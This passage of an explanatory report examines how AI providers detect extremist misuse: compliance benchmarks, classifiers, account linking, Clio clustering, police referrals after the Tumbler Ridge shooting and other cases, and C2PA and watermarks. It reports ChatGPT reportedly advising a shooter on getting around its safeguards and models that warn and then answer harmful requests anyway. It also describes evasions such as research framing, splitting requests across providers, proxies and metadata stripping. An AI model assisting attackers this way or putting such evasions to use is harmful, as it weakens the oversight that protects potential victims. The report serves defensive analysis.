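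The team graded the responses by how far the model complied and how much its answer would help. Full refusals made up 57% of responses. In another 15%, which the organisation calls "hedged compliance", the model began with a refusal but then supplied the content. Around a third of all responses gave *usable uplift*, meaning practical help beyond what a person could easily find on the web. Hadley explains that to judge this, the team used an AI agent to run equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person might have found in a comparable time, and graded how much more the model's answer offered. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, the team also graded the answer's accuracy.

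Hedged compliance, in which a model warns that a request is dangerous but answers it anyway, should be among the easier failures for a provider to catch. An output classifier can use the warning as a strong clue before the user finishes reading the response.

Framing had a large effect. The team made requests with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and with a benign one such as research. Changing only the stated purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) compares the 42% with the overall figure of 32% for usable answers, which makes the effect look smaller than it was. A model can reasonably give some weight to a user's purpose, because real researchers ask such questions, but these models could not check whether the stated purpose was true, and attackers have good reason to lie.

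This is an argument for classifiers that score a user's request separately from the reason given for it. The separation matters especially for closed groups, because members who already swap prompts can also share a framing that works.

The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security and certain kinds of planning. Hadley suspects that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. The two altered models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests, ranked lowest, along with two models from the French company Mistral.

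The exact ranking is uncertain. If the team spread its nearly 2,500 graded responses evenly, each model gave only about 90, and a percentage based on 90 answers has a margin of error of around ten points either way. The overall averages also give a little-used model the same weight as a popular one, so "around a third" does not measure a typical user's chance of getting help. Hadley describes the figures as lower bounds because the team did not retry or use jailbreaks. That seems right for how much help these models could be induced to give, but they may not do equally badly on kinds of misuse the team has yet to test.

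Above all, the benchmark measures how models respond, not how providers monitor accounts. A provider might flag and suspend an account even though its model answered the question, or never review an account whose requests its model always refused. The 57% refusal rate therefore doesn't estimate the sensitivity of that monitoring. The benchmark also can't be used to estimate a false-positive rate, because every prompt in it was harmful and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

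Tech Against Terrorism ran a larger test that autumn, with more than 130 models and hundreds of requests. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, so it could refuse nearly every request and still fail. This standard makes sense for subjects where one answer could do great harm, but it means that the 60% failure rate can't be compared with July's figures. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that every model with its safeguards removed failed. A company that hosts such a model could still screen prompts and outputs with its own classifiers.

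Neither test covers the slow, friendly conversation in which a chatbot comes to agree with a user's grievances. The Christchurch Call Foundation is working with Digital Public Square to fill this gap. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a planned benchmark that uses AI to simulate whole conversations, including ones that glorify terrorist attacks. It should be closer to how people use chatbots but, like those two tests, it will assess the chatbot's behaviour.

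### Testing the monitoring itself

Testing monitoring requires using the live service and seeing what happens to the account. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, came closer to this in spring 2026, when it covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that its prompts triggered safeguards on all four, such as refusals, removal of information or account suspensions, but that its testers got round them and obtained usable attack plans. The safeguards evidently recognised some of the requests as dangerous but did not create a lasting obstacle, which is the purpose of adding up scores over an account.

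Four covert tests can demonstrate a weakness but can't establish how common it is. To measure that, testers would need many accounts with realistic histories, most of them harmless, and a record of which ones the provider's system flagged. The accounts would have to include difficult cases, such as the translator, the satirist and the person who only asked for a lion. Testers could then calculate the per-account sensitivity and false-positive rate that the formula above requires.

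Providers have already given governments some of the necessary access to address other dangers. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI let the UK's AI Security Institute use its internal safety monitoring models while testing safeguards against biological misuse, and that Anthropic gave US and UK government researchers access to its classifier system to look for jailbreaks. A similar arrangement for extremist material would need testers who understand extremist symbols and jokes as well as the software.

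## Linking accounts and the gaps left by other services and local models

Some misuse becomes visible only when a provider compares accounts, because no single account sends anything that a classifier would flag. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst. Any honest customer might write it, but rival AI companies sent variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, collecting the answers to train their own models. Three of these campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total.

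A provider links accounts by looking for things that unrelated customers are unlikely to share, mainly a payment method, a device, an internet address, periods of activity that start and stop together, and near-identical prompts. In one of the three campaigns, Anthropic noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing, then used technical data attached to the requests to trace the accounts to particular researchers. A provider also needs these signals to enforce a ban, because a banned user can open another account, as the attacker in the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada did.

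Evidence from outside the service can help too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how investigators traced about 70 seemingly independent news websites to a single Claude account. The sites shared the same hosting and had published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Other operators in the report hid more carefully, using foreign phone numbers, rotating accounts and masking their internet addresses.

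These were mostly organisations in which someone paid for the accounts and directed the work. The report covers seven kinds of harm, but not violent extremism. The accounts of people in a 40-person closed group are harder to link, since members probably use their own phones and bank cards, at home, at whatever time suits them. If three of them make propaganda with the same hosted model, their accounts may have only a copied prompt in common.

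### When the link is wrong

Two accounts may share an internet address only because their owners live together. Suppose a provider bans 100 users, each of whom lives with three other customers, and half of the banned users open a second account at home. The provider would find 350 other accounts on those home connections, 50 belonging to banned users and 300 to their relatives or housemates, so only one linked account in seven would be a correct match. If each banned user were instead on a different campus network with 5,000 other customers, about one linked account in 10,000 would be correct.

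If two accounts share an internet connection, a shared tablet or bank card may add little evidence that they belong to one person, because members of a household may share all three. Near-identical prompts are weak evidence if the wording comes from a popular online guide. A provider may also mistake several people for one if they share a subscription, as some sovereign citizens do.

Errors also spread along chains of links. If account A shares a bank card with account B, and B once used the same café network as account C, a program that follows every link will put all three in one network. Commercial proxy services, which resell access to AI models, create many such chains. According to Anthropic, one ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the rival companies' traffic with requests from unrelated customers. An extremist who bought cheap access from such a service would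 be linked to thousands of strangers, and a ban on the whole network would not show what any one of them had done.

### Grouping conversations with Clio

A provider can also start from what people write. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns across millions of conversations without having staff read them. In its research form it works as follows:

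1. **Summarise.** A small model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wants done.
2. **Remove identifying detail.** The model's instructions tell it to leave out names, places and contact details. They also tell it to be specific about potentially harmful conversations, according to the prompt reproduced in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025).
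3. **Group.** Software turns each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm, k-means, then chooses a number of centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. **Describe.** A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private information.
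5. **Suppress.** The system discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. Another model then removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information.

Analysts see the surviving groups on a map and in a tree of subjects, arranged from broad to narrow. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, so expense is a minor obstacle.

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject, against 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 worrying subjects, including the glorification of violence and extremism, its accuracy was 84%. They attribute part of the drop to overlapping subjects and to the model's tendency not to write realistic harmful examples. People also checked the summaries of 200 real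 conversations and judged 96% accurate.

These are good results for finding large subjects, but they provide little evidence about finding small ones. Each worrying subject made up about an eighteenth of the test data, or over 1,000 conversations, while a real cell might produce 20 among many millions.

In the privacy test, Tamkin and colleagues used 5,000 real conversations. They found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations and 1.5% of the summaries, but in none of the final group descriptions. The scoring was done by a model that had been 98% accurate on a separate set of test examples.

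In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a harder case, in which an attacker plants conversations in the data to extract what a particular person told the model. They used their own copy of the system and artificial medical chats. With Claude models and a sample of 1,000 chats, an attacker who knew the target's age, gender and one symptom identified the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% by guessing from those facts alone. With 100,000 chats and an attacker who knew five symptoms, a more cautious version of the attack exposed only 2% of targets, but every disease it named was correct.

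Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and opened it to outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing the text. If a group of conversations shows misuse, the company passes the aggregated data to its safety staff. Anthropic (2026) also describes newer monitoring that samples conversations every day to show daily and hourly patterns. Anthropic used this method to study the economy, but it could also show a sudden rise in requests about an attacker.

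Before releasing the pilot's data, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from it, and they could not. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) argues that planting conversations would be impractical, partly because the company reveals the sampling period only after a study. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn enough about a study to try it. The risk to a typical user seems small, but the Imperial College test can't resolve this disagreement because it assumed an attacker who works only from published results.

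### The same rule protects a congregation and hides a cell

A five-person cell and a five-person prayer group can look much alike in Clio. Each is a few accounts with an unusual shared interest, and the minimum group size removes both. This is deliberate, because Anthropic considers it a privacy harm if someone learns a sensitive fact about the members of a recognisable local congregation. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially.

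A formal guarantee would have a similar effect. *Urania* (2025) describes how to summarise conversations with *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the result. In its basic form, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where the designer chooses ε. If ε is 0.5, the factor is about 1.65, so an analyst could not reliably tell whether the data included one dangerous conversation.

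Anthropic runs Clio differently when looking for misuse. According to Tamkin and colleagues, safety runs skip the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Anthropic promises users that staff cannot see raw conversations and that the system never analyses a specific individual, but this describes the research version. In a safety run, the prayer group's privacy depends on who has access and how well they use their judgement.

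Clio's safety runs have found misuse that was invisible in any one conversation. In one case, many accounts asked for search keywords on the same subject. None of the conversations broke the rules, but the accounts were an automated spam network. Clio also helped find weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers, which often missed translations of sexually explicit material and wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

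A small cell would still be hard to find without the minimum size. Suppose the cell has 20 relevant conversations and a run samples 1% of all traffic. The chance that the sample includes none of them is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The chance that it includes at least two, the fewest that could form a group, is under 2%. Even if the provider analysed every conversation, k-means might well put the 20 into a much larger group, such as one about motivational slogans. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

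The provider could instead group only conversations that a classifier has already flagged. This would make a cell much easier to see if the classifier had flagged its members. It would also increase the risk of reading too much into a group's title. Anthropic warns that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions slightly favour titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour. At the time of the 2024 paper, the company did not automatically ban or restrict accounts based on Clio's groups alone.

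### A Russian influence campaign

Once a provider has a suspicious set of accounts, it can look for their output elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (25 August 2026) is a useful example because investigators had evidence from both the accounts and their output elsewhere. They began with AI-generated social media posts and found a much larger operation around the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel.

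The account data showed that the users wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mainly for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic signs that they were Russian. They used VPNs, which hide a user's real internet address, because OpenAI does not offer access from Russia. One user generated logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of the channels' activity.

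The rest of the information came from the open web, where OpenAI found the posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some appeared under the institute's name and others came from accounts that posed as ordinary people. The posts led to the institute's website, but OpenAI's models had not written the articles there. Investigators checked 36 of the articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, sometimes with the wrong academic credited. An article on German politics referred to the "Svetofor coalition", apparently a machine translation of a Slavic word for traffic light.

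The investigators could also judge how far the campaign had spread from its public pages. Most posts had few views, but the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The investigators could not work out how the users in Russia were connected to the institute or to a few real people in Israel who may have represented it.

If all the posts had stayed in closed groups, OpenAI would still have had the Russian prompts, the VPNs and the instructions to hide the users' origin, which would probably have been enough to ban the accounts. If the prompts named the institute, investigators could also have found its website. But they would not have known whether anyone had posted the comments, from which accounts, or how many people had seen them.

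The group member who asked for a lion poster would leave even less to follow, since the prompts contain no organisation's name and there is no public website. The requests for channel summaries may be an exception. If a member of a closed group pastes its messages into a chatbot for summary or translation, the provider receives part of a conversation it otherwise could not see. This depends entirely on the member's habits, so a provider could not rely on it.

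Even public posts can be hard to match to a model's output. In a case involving Russian state media, Anthropic traced Claude's output to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views and to text that aired, but could not determine how much of the outlets' output had passed through Claude.

### Splitting the work between providers

When a group uses several providers, each provider has less evidence of the misuse. Anthropic's September report describes a set of fake dating apps that used different companies' models for different jobs. Claude played the invented partners and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, another company's small model suggested replies for paid workers to send, and an image model made the profile pictures. The instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

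An extremist group could divide its work in the same way without much planning. One member might make pictures with a favourite image tool while another writes captions in a chatbot, because those are the tools they know. If each provider reviews any account that makes ten suspicious requests in a month, someone who splits 12 requests evenly among three providers would not be reviewed by any of them. Anthropic told the other companies what it had learned about the dating apps, but only after it had recognised the operation as harmful, and a provider that has seen only the picture of the lion has no reason to contact anyone.

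Users do not always know which provider has their data. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through a proxy network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and presented the answers as if its Kimi model had written them. Anthropic received the text of those requests, but under the proxy network's accounts. It might therefore recognise a request for propaganda but have no account for the person who made it.

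### Models that leave no provider logs

Account linking and Clio don't help when someone runs an open-weight model at home. Several sources from 2025 and 2026 describe this as a gap, but none gives a reliable estimate of how often extremists run models this way.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an organisation led by technology companies, brought together specialists from industry, government and civil society to study the misuse of AI. GIFCT's *Artificial Intelligence Working Group Report* (2025) says that risks remain while some models, including open-source ones, lack safeguards, and that safety measures can rarely stop determined misuse. It ranks threats by likelihood and impact, based partly on completed and foiled attacks, but does not count how many of those attacks involved local models.

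There is better evidence that people move to such models when a provider obstructs them. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company had seen this happen after its safeguards or enforcement caused too much friction, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). In Mali, a consultant for the security authorities used Claude to build a surveillance system, which the government then ran locally on other models. That was a state project with a paid specialist, so it shows the move is possible but not that a typical extremist group would make it.

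The evidence on extremists' use of local models is indirect. Neves found that Islamic State supporters have asked one another about "dark" models, which shows interest but not regular use. Tech Against Terrorism's July benchmark measured what open-weight models would answer, not who was using them. Published cases probably also understate local use, because a provider can search its logs and report what it finds, whereas the use of a model on someone's laptop may come to light only if police seize the laptop or the user talks about it.

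Not everyone who could avoid a provider will do so, because a hosted chatbot works on any phone, while a local model requires suitable hardware and some technical knowledge. The Telegram channels that teach supporters about AI may make these requirements less of an obstacle, since one member who learns to run a model can make material for the whole group. Stricter blocking by providers could therefore reduce casual misuse while making the most committed users harder to detect.

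The companies that distribute and host open-weight models still have some control. A site that offers models for download can remove versions altered to answer any request and suspend the people who upload them, though it can't delete copies that users already have. A company that lets customers train a hosted model further on their own material can screen requests and check whether anyone is training a model on terrorist propaganda. GIFCT hopes to help its partners flag suspicious training of this kind. Its report also lists technical protections against modifying models, but safeguards built into hardware are mostly untested at scale, according to the report.

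## Human review, account bans and referrals to police

Classifiers and account links only give a provider a list of suspicious accounts, and reviewers must then decide what to do about each one. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or make a *referral*, which is a report to the police that the provider makes on its own initiative. Referrals matter for closed groups because the police can seize a phone and read the chats on it, which the provider can't do. But providers refer few users, and in the best-known case OpenAI decided not to make a referral.

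### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning", its vice president of global policy wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some recommended going to the police, but leadership overruled them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026).

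On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured. Reports such as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) made the ban public within two weeks.

OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account only after her name became public. Its system for catching banned users had missed the account, which OpenAI gave to the police. O'Leary did not describe the account's contents in the letter, so readers cannot tell from it whether the later conversations contained clearer warnings than the earlier ones.

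In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California for negligence. Witnesses to the shooting brought 30 of the lawsuits in September after mediation failed, and Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from it (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

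On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the attacker's ChatGPT logs be released on 8 December. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes the ruling, which concerns public access, not whether OpenAI was negligent. Mother Jones had already reported, citing unnamed sources, that ChatGPT praised ammunition equipment the attacker had made and advised her on getting around its safeguards. The logs should let outsiders check this and judge how alarming the June 2025 messages were. However, Corley excluded the conversations about making weapons and explosives, which may be among the most important.

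### From imminent planning to imminent risk

OpenAI used to look for planning when deciding whether to refer a user to police. A complete plan has a target, a means and a time, but a dangerous person may never type all of these into a chatbot. OpenAI therefore revised its criteria, with help from specialists in mental health, behaviour and policing, so that reviewers can refer a user who has not stated them. O’Leary wrote that under the revised criteria the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

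Suppose a user writes for weeks about hating his classmates, admires past school shooters and mentions that he now has a rifle, but gives no date and describes no plan. OpenAI might well have only banned him under the old test, but it could also call the police under the revised one.

According to the letter, the work with specialists dates from "several months" earlier, so it probably began before the attack. Yet the change did not lead OpenAI to report the account it had already banned. A provider that lowers its threshold can apply the new test to its past bans for violence. This should take fairly little work, because reviewers have already read these accounts. O'Leary did not say whether OpenAI had reviewed its past bans in this way.

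OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, describes the current process. Trained reviewers read a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. In that investigation, staff assess the risk against structured criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. If they find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. Users can appeal against bans.

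The revised policy therefore still uses the word "imminent", which is a problem because a test limited to the next few days will miss somebody who takes most of a year to act. Eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so OpenAI may have been right in June 2025 that no attack was imminent. OpenAI would now refer the same account, so its reviewers presumably read the word more loosely than they used to, but the policy gives no worked examples to show how loosely.

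### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI said in a post of 30 October that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, and that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), the company did not say which countries and agencies received the reports, how many concerned threats to particular people, how many led to arrests or charges, how many users or conversations they came from, or how the total compares with earlier quarters.

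Two other missing numbers would be more useful for judging the threshold: how many cases reviewers investigated in depth but did not refer, and how often the police found a serious threat. If the police found one in 150 of the 200 cases, there would probably be more dangerous people just below the threshold, and OpenAI should consider lowering it. If they found a serious threat in only 5 of the 200, lowering the threshold would mostly add referrals of harmless people.

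OpenAI's regular transparency figures don't count referrals to police. *Trust & transparency* counts 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026. In the previous half-year, OpenAI received 10 and disclosed data in response to one. The authorities initiate an emergency request, whereas the company initiates a referral, so the two counts can't be added together or used to check each other.

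The company also sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. That is about 63,000 a quarter, roughly 300 times the number of referrals for violence. The gap makes sense because an image of child abuse is usually illegal in itself, while a violent sentence may be fiction, anger or a joke.

More data may come in early 2027, when OpenAI plans to publish the first of its six-monthly Community Safety Reports, covering July to December 2026. It has promised anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but, as Rijo notes, it has not committed to publishing counts of bans or a breakdown of referrals by country. Outsiders need those figures to assess its threshold.

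### Anthropic's referrals, and Meta's position

Reporters have described three referrals to police by Anthropic since August 2026. On a Friday in August, a user in San Francisco told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic told the police the following Tuesday morning and banned the account. The man told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking, and the police had not arrested him as of 4 September (Brinsa, 2026, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*).

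On 26 September a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring picked up the messages and a human review team reported them. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. She later said that she used AI like a "diary" (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*).

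In the third case, a South Korean man who disliked Claude's answers threatened on 24 November to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic told the FBI, which told the Korean police. *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (김, 2026) reports that officers visited his flat on 2 December with a special unit on standby, found no explosives and accepted that he posed no danger. *惊动FBI！韩国男子对AI扬言“炸Anthropic总部”，韩警方上门排查* (林 and 杨, 2026) reports that the police were still considering whether a threat typed to a chatbot, and never posted in public, could be punished.

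All three users named a target outright, so even the older OpenAI test might have caught some of them. Two of the three threatened Anthropic, and a company may well act faster on a threat to itself than on one to a stranger. Referrals across borders can also be slow. The Korean police reached the man eight days after he wrote the message, which would have been too late if he had meant to act that week.

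Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to give data to the police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm. Brinsa complains that Anthropic has not published who makes the decision, how quickly, or by what threshold, but does not argue that it should have kept quiet in San Francisco or Florida. According to Brinsa, a November study from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, found that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Baidu had clear rules about what users may not do but said very little about who at the company deals with violations. The study did not cover Google.

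Meta's position is different because other companies run its open-weight Llama models. The documentation for Llama 4 Maverick makes those companies responsible for reducing the risks of whatever they build with it. If a shop runs a customer service bot on Llama and a customer types a threat into it, the shop has to notice the threat and decide whether to call the police. Many such businesses probably have nobody trained to do this.

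### The Brazilian farmer

In Brazil, a referral from OpenAI led to a man's arrest before any attack had taken place. For about two months, the 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo sent ChatGPT messages that, according to the police, pointed to a plan to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The justice ministry's cybercrime unit passed the information to the state police, who arrested him three days later, on 19 June 2026. They believed he meant to kill the boy by 20 June, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), which carries the BBC's reporting in Ukrainian.

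Officers found four bottles of unidentified substances and a noose in the farmer's house. A police chief said everything the platform had told them proved true. That claim seems too strong, since investigators were still waiting for test results in September, and a noose is better evidence of a risk of suicide than of murder. The farmer denies that he meant to harm his son. He spent 54 days in custody before a conditional release on 13 August, with an electronic tag and a ban on contacting the boy or his mother. As of 20 September he faced no charge, though the investigation continued.

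The farmer's lawyer objects that OpenAI supplied only half of the conversation. Investigators confirm that they received the user's details and his messages but not ChatGPT's replies, according to Закон і Бізнес's *«Окрема думка» реальності* (2026). A chatbot's reply can change the meaning of the next message. "Tomorrow, at the school gate" is alarming on its own, but much less so if ChatGPT had just asked where the next scene of a story should take place. The replies could also make the user's messages look worse, for example if he had continued planning an attack after ChatGPT tried to talk him out of it. Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, reports that specialists questioned the limits of such evidence and stressed the need to examine whole conversations.

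Sending police the model's replies as well as the user's messages would expose more of the user's private life, but withholding the replies does little to protect someone the provider has already decided to report to them as a possible murderer. Police who must decide within hours whether to break down a door also need the context more than a court does months later.

Brazilian law poses a further difficulty because a crime generally requires the person to have started carrying it out. The defence says the farmer never did, and the lawyer told the BBC that if talking nonsense to an AI were a crime, everyone would have to go to prison. The police may still have been right to visit the house. The danger to a child can justify a referral even if it never produces a conviction, so conviction counts would be a poor measure of whether providers refer the right people.

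### Arguments over a lower threshold

The main argument for referring more people to the police is that a missed attack does far more harm than an unnecessary police visit. Tumbler Ridge is a powerful example, especially as some of OpenAI's staff wanted to report the shooter's account, but it was chosen with hindsight. OpenAI's reviewers have probably read many similar accounts whose owners never hurt anybody, and a fair test of a lower threshold would have to count those people too. Nobody knows whether the police would have prevented the shooting if they had received a report eight months earlier, or whether they would have spoken to the shooter once and closed the file.

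One argument against a lower threshold for police referrals is that it would bring in mostly harmless people, even with careful reviewers, because real attackers are so rare. For these people, a referral can mean armed officers at the door or weeks in a cell. Some cases are hard to classify even afterwards. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* describes a man who was sentenced to eight years' probation after OpenAI reported him. His lawyer said that the man owned no guns, although he had boasted to ChatGPT that he did. A shooting was less likely if he had no guns, but his threat could still harm his former girlfriend.

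Police overload is a weaker objection at present volumes. If each referral took an officer two full days, OpenAI's 200 a quarter would occupy six or seven officers, spread across however many countries were involved. If violence referrals rose to the level of OpenAI's child exploitation reports, they would occupy about 2,000 officers at the same rate, for one company's users. A modest lowering of the threshold would therefore not overload police, but a very large expansion could, as could several reports suddenly reaching a small local force.

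Referrals to police may also drive users away. After the Florida arrest, the county sheriff, Carmine Marceno, told the public that "you are never truly anonymous" when using AI. A committed extremist who hears this can switch to an open-weight model, as some of Anthropic's users already have. A troubled teenager may stop telling anyone, which would be a loss if the chatbot might have calmed them down or pointed them to help. So far there is only anecdotal evidence about how many people referrals drive away and whether they are mainly the dangerous ones.

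On balance, OpenAI's revised test seems better than the old one. It removes a requirement that many real attackers would not meet, and the number of referrals is still small. The evidence doesn't yet support lowering the threshold much further. Some cases may call for someone other than the police. OpenAI can notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if its reviewers see signs of acute distress, and in April it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact. These measures are mainly for users in distress, and a contact may be no help if the user is planning violence with friends or against the contact.

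### What a ban does

A ban stops the user from making more material with that account, but it also stops the provider from seeing what the user does next. OpenAI saw nothing more in Van Rootselaar's first account after June 2025, and it did not recognise her second account as hers. If she had gone to another company, OpenAI could not have noticed her at all, and the new provider would have had no record of her earlier conversations. Those conversations remain useful as evidence, since OpenAI could still identify the first account eight months later.

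If a provider bans a user it considers dangerous without referring them to the police, nobody may be watching that user afterwards. Reviewers who are about to ban someone for violence should treat this as their last good chance to decide on a referral, because they will get no further evidence from that account.

The alternative is to leave the account open and watch it. This might reveal a target or a date, but the provider would knowingly be serving someone it thought might kill, and secretly monitoring a person who may have done nothing wrong. OpenAI has announced an intermediate measure. According to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which a user seems to fixate on violence, and the company may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. A pause gives reviewers time and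 keeps the user's history in one place, if the user waits for it to end instead of opening another account.

Bans are even less effective against a closed group. If a provider bans the person who made the lion poster, the other 39 members keep their copies, and any of them can use an account with a clean record to request the next one. The banned member can also tell the others which request got the account closed.

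## Signed metadata and watermarks, and what survives forwarding

Copies of the lion poster that stay in the group after a ban may contain marks from the provider that help trace their origin. *Signed metadata* is a cryptographically signed record of origin attached to a file. A *watermark* is a hidden statistical signal in the content itself, which a matching detector can find. Forwarding often removes signed metadata, but image watermarks survive most of the changes it makes to a picture. Editing the words weakens a text watermark, and a typical chat message is too short for a detector to find one.

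### How C2PA signs and checks a file

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group. Camera makers and photo editors use it as well as AI companies. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, describe the record it creates, called a *manifest*. For the poster, the provider's software would do the following:

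1. Write the manifest, which might state that an AI model created the file and name the tool.
2. Compute a *hash* of the file, a short code that comes out differently if even one byte changes, and add it to the manifest.
3. Sign the manifest with a secret key and attach a certificate that links the key to the provider.

Anyone who receives the file can open it in a C2PA reader. The reader recomputes the hash to see whether the file has changed, checks the signature with the matching public key, and checks whether the certificate's issuer is on its list of trusted issuers. If all three checks pass, the recipient knows that the holder of the key made these statements about this exact file. The statements could still be false, since the signature only protects them against later changes.

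The hash in a signed manifest matches only the exact bytes of the original file. If a messaging app shrinks an image before sending it, the hash no longer matches, even though group members see the same picture. The app may also drop the manifest when it saves the smaller copy, which leaves nothing to check. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, file format changes and screenshots among the things that can remove or break the metadata.

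C2PA also allows a looser link between the manifest and the picture. The link can be a watermark or a *perceptual hash*, a short code computed from the picture that changes only slightly when somebody slightly changes the file. Both tolerate recompression, but that tolerance may also let an attacker craft a different picture that matches the same record.

### How image watermarks work

Google DeepMind's SynthID is the best-documented large watermarking system. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) report in *SynthID-Image* that Google had used it to watermark more than ten billion images and video frames.

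It consists of two neural networks. The *encoder* takes a finished picture and changes its pixels by amounts too small for people to see. The *decoder* takes any picture and gives it a score, which is higher if the picture seems to contain the mark. Engineers train the two together. The encoder marks a picture, a program crops, compresses or otherwise alters it at random, and the decoder has to tell the result from an unmarked picture. The engineers keep adjusting both networks to reduce the decoder's errors, subject to one condition:

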